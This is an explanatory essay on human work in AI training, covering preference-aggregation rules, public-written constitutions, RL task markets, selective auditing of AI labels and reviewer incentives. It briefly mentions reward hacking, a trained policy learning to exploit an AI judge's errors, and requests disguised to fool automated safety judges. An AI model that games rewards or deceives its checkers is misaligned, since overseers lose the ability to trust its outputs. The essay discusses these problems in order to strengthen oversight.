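A developer who has to choose one answer for everyone also needs a rule for combining people's preferences. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of such rules:

combined score = (average of each person's score^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

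The number α sets how much the rule protects people who are badly served. Suppose ten users score two answers to the grandmother question. Six score the honest advice at 0.9, and four score it at 0.2. All ten score a balanced answer at 0.6.

| Rule | Honest advice | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, the ordinary average | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| α = 1, the geometric mean | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| α = ∞, the lowest score | 0.20 | 0.60 |

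The ordinary average narrowly favours the honest advice, as a majority vote would, while the other two rules favour the balanced answer. All three use the same ten people's scores, so better predictions of those scores wouldn't show which rule is right. The formula also treats one person's 0.6 as equal to another's, and some philosophers doubt that values can be compared on a single scale.

### Asking the public

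If no answer suits everyone, people may still accept one reached by a fair procedure. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried to build such a procedure by letting members of the public write the principles for a model. They recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on those of others.

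The researchers didn't simply pick the statements with the most votes. A program grouped participants by how they voted, which produced two groups, and then gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose two-thirds of participants are in group A and the rest are in group B. If 95% of group A and 30% of group B agree with a statement, it has 73% support overall but scores 0.29. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49, so it ranks higher despite having fewer supporters. The cutoff in the study was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with roughly 85% support in each group.

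*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because it keeps a large group from outvoting a smaller one. But it protects only the groups that the program finds, and a small minority spread across both would still be outvoted. The method also leaves out whatever the groups disagree on, so it gives the model no guidance on the most contested questions. The researchers didn't say what the model should do when two principles conflict, either.

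The researchers' other choices included writing 21 statements to start the discussion, removing duplicates and off-topic suggestions, and rewording the winning statements as instructions for an AI judge. They kept 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

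Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models did equally well on general knowledge and maths, and people who tried both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

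The public's model gave answers to political surveys that were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give an opinion, which fits the participants' request for impartiality. Training a model to copy the public's opinions would have produced a better score on this test, but it would have ignored what people asked for.

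In a project with 1,000 participants, OpenAI looked for places where people's rankings differed from those based on its Model Spec, and turned these disagreements into proposed changes. In one version, a language model found the disagreements, wrote new rules and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher did better on at least one sensitive conversation, recognising, as the automated version did not, that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading responses by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

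The participants also had less power than those who voted on Polis. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had reasons to be careful, since people who rank single answers may not consider wider effects, such as large-scale political manipulation. The project focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. OpenAI acknowledges that a highly automated process may lack legitimacy. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

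## What work is left for people, and how should it be spent?

When checkers, reward models and AI judges score a model's outputs, much of the human work is writing the questions, answer keys, tests and rubrics that the scores depend on, and then looking for mistakes in the results.

### From marking outputs to building checks

Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that experts under contract to AI labs design tasks, write the expected solutions, decide what should earn a reward and sometimes grade outputs. Finance professionals, doctors and lawyers each do this for tasks in their own field.

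Many of these tasks belong to a training environment, which consists of a starting state, a set of actions the model can take and a way to score the result. Suppose a laboratory wants to train its model to summarise sales by region in a spreadsheet. Software engineers build a copy of the spreadsheet program. Someone who knows the work supplies the raw figures, writes the request and produces the correct table. A checker then compares the model's table with the correct one. One copy of the program can support hundreds of tasks, but each task needs its own request and reference answer.

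For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people who build or buy reinforcement learning environments about their work. These sources were most concerned about reward hacking, and one founder said that making a scoring program resistant to it takes many rounds of revision. A task the model never solves may be impossible, so a second person tries it without seeing the solution. Several sources wanted the model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of attempts. Once it succeeds on about 70%, a lab might drop the task for harder ones.

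Tasks therefore wear out, and somebody or something has to keep writing new ones as models improve.

For code, a program can do much of this. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that began with about 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software projects. It selected changes that came with tests, and a language model worked out how to install each project. The pipeline kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and the fix broke nothing that had worked before. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original changes. No annotator labelled them, but programmers had written the fixes and tests for their own purposes, much as scientists supplied labels for the citation judge by citing papers.

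Language models can draft rubrics too. Kourabi and Patel see promise in this, but at the start of 2026 people still wrote most of the rubrics labs used.

### One maths question

An essay by a researcher who trains language models, circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, follows this kind of work from the other side. A friend whom the essay calls R was studying maths and philosophy, and wrote questions for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. Each question went through several steps:

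1. R writes a question with a single, complete final answer.
2. The model receives the answer and tries to write a correct derivation.
3. R marks the first line that is wrong and writes the correct step.
4. The model tries again from the corrected step, and R repeats the process until the whole derivation is right. This usually takes up to three or four corrections.

Other mathematicians on the platform have to approve the question and its answer. R also did these reviews, which made up half of the tasks and paid $25 an hour, against an advertised rate of $50. If both kinds of task take equally long, the average is $37.50 an hour, before counting two hours of unpaid preparation.

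Outlier paid nothing for a question that the model answered correctly and quickly, because it counted as too easy. For example, a question asking for the sum of the primes below 20 would earn nothing today. According to circe, a person could spend an hour inventing questions without being paid.

The rule makes sense for training, but workers lose out as the model improves, because a question that was hard enough for last year's model may be worthless this year. R enjoyed looking for questions the model would get wrong. His work ended when Outlier deactivated his account for a violation it declined to specify.

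This is one worker's experience as told by a friend, and it may not be typical, but it shows that "checkable" maths involved two kinds of human label. R's final answer could be used to score any number of later attempts, while his line-by-line corrections applied to only one output. If the strong claim is right, people would no longer need to do the second kind of labelling.

### What the market figures show

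In February 2026, Chetan Rane, a head of product at Scale AI, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Scale AI sells this work, so it has a reason to present it as the future. Because the figure is a share, it doesn't show whether the company's other human work shrank or grew more slowly.

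Barber and Denain found that companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, including Mercor and Surge, now sell environments as well. They appeal to buyers partly because they can quickly find people to write tasks. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 newer companies that specialise in environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. They estimate that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

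A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's sources. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that buyers should pay for quality, because computing costs more than most tasks do. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $480

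If a laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, and its assumptions favour its case. With 16 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the total would be $600. Even at $600, a faulty task could waste more than it cost to write.

Under the same assumptions, a task that costs $200 to $2,000 yields 320 scored attempts (five runs of 64), so each label costs roughly $0.63 to $6.25. That is not obviously cheaper than a human comparison, which Lambert puts at a dollar or more, but these attempts are far longer than an ordinary chat answer. The annotators who judged computer tasks for Sun and colleagues needed about 47 minutes per attempt, which would cost much more than $6.25 at the rates R was paid.

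Figures for total spending are less reliable. In *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, written for a recruitment company, Lu (2025) cites an estimate from TIME magazine that each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-generated data. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments alone in the following year. By contrast, PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an OpenAI forecast that training data would cost $500 million for the year and that this cost would fall. These figures are second-hand and may not cover the same things. For example, "training data" could include licences for books and news but leave out environments.

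Estimates of the whole market are less reliable. For 2024, Lu cites one research firm's estimate of $3.77 billion, while Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, cites another's of $1.2 billion. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's revenue alone that year at more than $1.4 billion, so $1.2 billion for the whole market is probably much too low.

The clearest change in employment came at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 annotators, mostly generalists, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). At the same time, xAI said it would increase its team of specialists in areas such as medicine and finance tenfold. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) puts xAI tutors' pay at $45 to $100 an hour. xAI may have paused its specialist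 hiring by June 2026, according to Miller (2026) in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*.

Specialist data jobs elsewhere aren't safe from cuts either. Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that Scale AI cut dozens of jobs in 2026 from the team that serves leading AI companies, citing its clients' changing needs. Other layoffs have little to do with training methods. In April 2026 the outsourcing company Sama laid off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. Workers told Arends they had heard that the cause was a Swedish newspaper's exposé about Meta's camera glasses.

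Meanwhile, new kinds of workers have joined. In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) described start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Kourabi and Patel also saw spending grow on photography, music and design, where the creative experts discussed earlier work.

The kind of human work that goes into training has clearly changed, with more of it spent on tasks and checks and more requiring expertise. Spending probably rose through 2025 and into 2026, though the OpenAI forecast is a reason for doubt. Nobody seems to publish the hours people work, which could be falling even as spending rises. Lu gives pay rates from $15 an hour for beginners to over $500 for experts. A billion dollars pays for about 67 million hours at $15 an hour, but only 10 million at $100.

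### Where human labels help most

Many datasets still need a label for every item, and a developer has to decide which items people should label. Suppose an AI labels 10,000 items and gets 90% of them right. Its confidence is high on 8,000 items, and 97% of those labels are correct. On the other 2,000, only 62% are correct. People label 95% of items correctly, but a human label costs ten units and an AI label costs one.

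| Method | Wrong labels | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels everything | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People label everything | 500 | 100,000 |
| AI labels everything, people redo the 2,000 doubtful items | 340 | 30,000 |
| AI labels everything, people redo 2,000 items at random | 900 | 30,000 |

Of the AI's 1,000 mistakes, 240 are among the confident items and 760 among the doubtful ones. People who redo the doubtful items make 100 mistakes there, which leaves 340 in total. The combination makes fewer mistakes than people working alone because they would have made 400 on the confident items. It also costs 70% less, and would cost 79% less if human labels cost a hundred times as much as AI labels. The saving can't exceed 80%, because people still label a fifth of the items.

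If the AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, as in the last row of the table, the items it doubts are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, and the same 20,000 units of human work remove only 100 mistakes. True labels for randomly chosen questions also helped little in the maths experiments by Wang and colleagues.

The example also assumes that people are as accurate on the doubtful items as on the rest. If the doubtful items are hard for everyone, people might be right on 85% of them and 97.5% of the others, which still averages 95%. People working alone would still make 500 mistakes, but the combination would make 540, so it would still be far cheaper but no longer more accurate.

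A developer can test the AI's confidence by having people label a sample of the items the AI was confident about. With a sample of 400, the standard error on a 97% accuracy rate is less than one percentage point. But the result can go out of date if the items come from a policy that is still being trained, because the policy may learn to exploit the AI's errors.

### Auditing without trusting the confidence

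*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this assumption by adjusting how much people check as they go along. The developer chooses what share of the AI's mistakes may go unreviewed. The method then keeps a confidence threshold, and auditors check every item below it and a random sample of the items above it.

Suppose the developer allows 20% of mistakes to escape, and auditors check 10% of the items above the threshold. Correct labels leave the threshold where it is. When an auditor finds a mistake, it moves by

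mistake above the threshold: up by step × (1 − 0.1 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 7 × step

mistake below the threshold: down by step × 0.2

The upward move is 35 times as large as the downward one. A mistake found in a 10% sample suggests that about nine others got through, so auditors need to check more. The system has already caught any mistake found below the threshold, so it can check slightly less. The two moves balance when 20% of mistakes escape.

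Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of mistakes that escape stays close to the target:

distance from target ≤ (1/step + 1/sampling rate) / expected number of AI mistakes

With a step of 0.02 and 1,000 mistakes, the distance is at most (50 + 10)/1,000, or six percentage points. With 10,000 mistakes, it is at most 0.6 points. The confidence scores don't appear in the formula, so the guarantee holds even if they are worthless or the policy is learning to exploit them. But the guarantee is about expected numbers, so a single unlucky run can still miss the target.

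Good confidence scores reduce the number of items people have to review. In the earlier example, auditors who checked the 2,000 doubtful items and 10% of the others would review 2,800 items and miss about 22% of the AI's mistakes. With useless scores, they would have to review about 7,800 items to do as well. Sampling the confident items adds 8,000 units to the cost of 30,000, which is reasonable because it shows when the AI's confidence stops being reliable.

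The guarantee means little if mistakes are rare. If the AI made ten mistakes in 10,000 items, the formula would allow a margin of 600 percentage points. A variant of the method instead limits the share of all items that are labeled wrongly, and its margin for the same 10,000 items is only 0.6 points.

In one test, GPT-5.4 judged each of 7,040 responses to harmful requests eight times, and its confidence was the share of votes that called the response safe. All versions of the method kept the share of escaped mistakes close to the target. On StrongREJECT, a smaller set that includes requests disguised to fool automated judges, the two more efficient versions slightly exceeded the target. That set contained fewer than 300 unsafe responses, few enough that the proof allows for missing the target. The most efficient version also let through somewhat too many mistakes on ImageNet, a large collection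 of labelled photographs, but it usually needed the fewest audits.

The proof assumes that auditors are always right. This is a strong assumption, because people who spend the day looking at labels that are nearly always correct may miss the few that are wrong.

### Paying reviewers to stay alert

Reviewers often have to decide whether to accept the AI's label. The better the AI is, the less they gain by checking it closely. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that organisations may respond by avoiding better AI, accepting its occasional failures, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

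Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and always reveals a mistake. The company pays a bonus whenever the final label is right. A reviewer who accepts the AI's label without looking loses the bonus only when the AI is wrong, so checking is worthwhile only if

bonus ≥ cost of checking / AI error rate

If the AI is wrong on 10% of items, the bonus has to be at least $10. If it is wrong on 1%, the bonus has to be $100, and the company will pay it on almost every item.

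Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem isn't limited to this simple bonus. If pay depends only on how accurate the final labels are, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI mistakes become rarer. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth but can't stop it. The proof covers random checks of a reviewer's work and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers.

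Bastani and Cachon advise using AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others, so that people know where to look. Sending reviewers only the doubtful items follows this advice. In the earlier example, 38% of those items are wrong, and a bonus of about $2.60 would be enough. For the confident items, of which 3% are wrong, the bonus would have to be about $33.

Selective auditing depends on random checks of items the AI labels with confidence. Auditors have the least reason to pay attention to these items, so the method's guarantee is weakest there. If a bored auditor accepts a wrong label, the threshold doesn't rise, and the method treats the label as correct.

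Yin and colleagues propose that the company deliberately show a wrong AI label on a small share of items and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting each one. If 5% of items contain a planted mistake and each correction earns $20, a careful check earns the reviewer 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, however accurate the AI is. The reviewer doesn't know which items contain planted mistakes, so they have a reason to check them all.

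The company can plant a mistake by altering a correct label or by reusing a real AI mistake that somebody corrected earlier. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as plants, but there are only so many of them. Either way, the company must already know the right answer, so this method also depends on some labels that people have checked carefully.

In two simulated studies by Yin and colleagues, combining planted mistakes with a careful choice of items cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% in one and 70% in the other. The studies assumed a formula for how effort responds to pay and did not observe real annotators, who may also care about doing a good job or resent being tricked. They also assumed that a reviewer who tries hard enough will find every mistake, which is plausible for a mislabelled photograph but less so for a subtle error in a proof or a medical answer.

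Reviewers may also consult their own AI. A researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors aren't just using language models. A reviewer who relied on a chatbot would catch a crude planted mistake and earn the bonus, but might well miss the mistakes that most models make. Planting real errors that several models have made would give reviewers a better reason to think for themselves.
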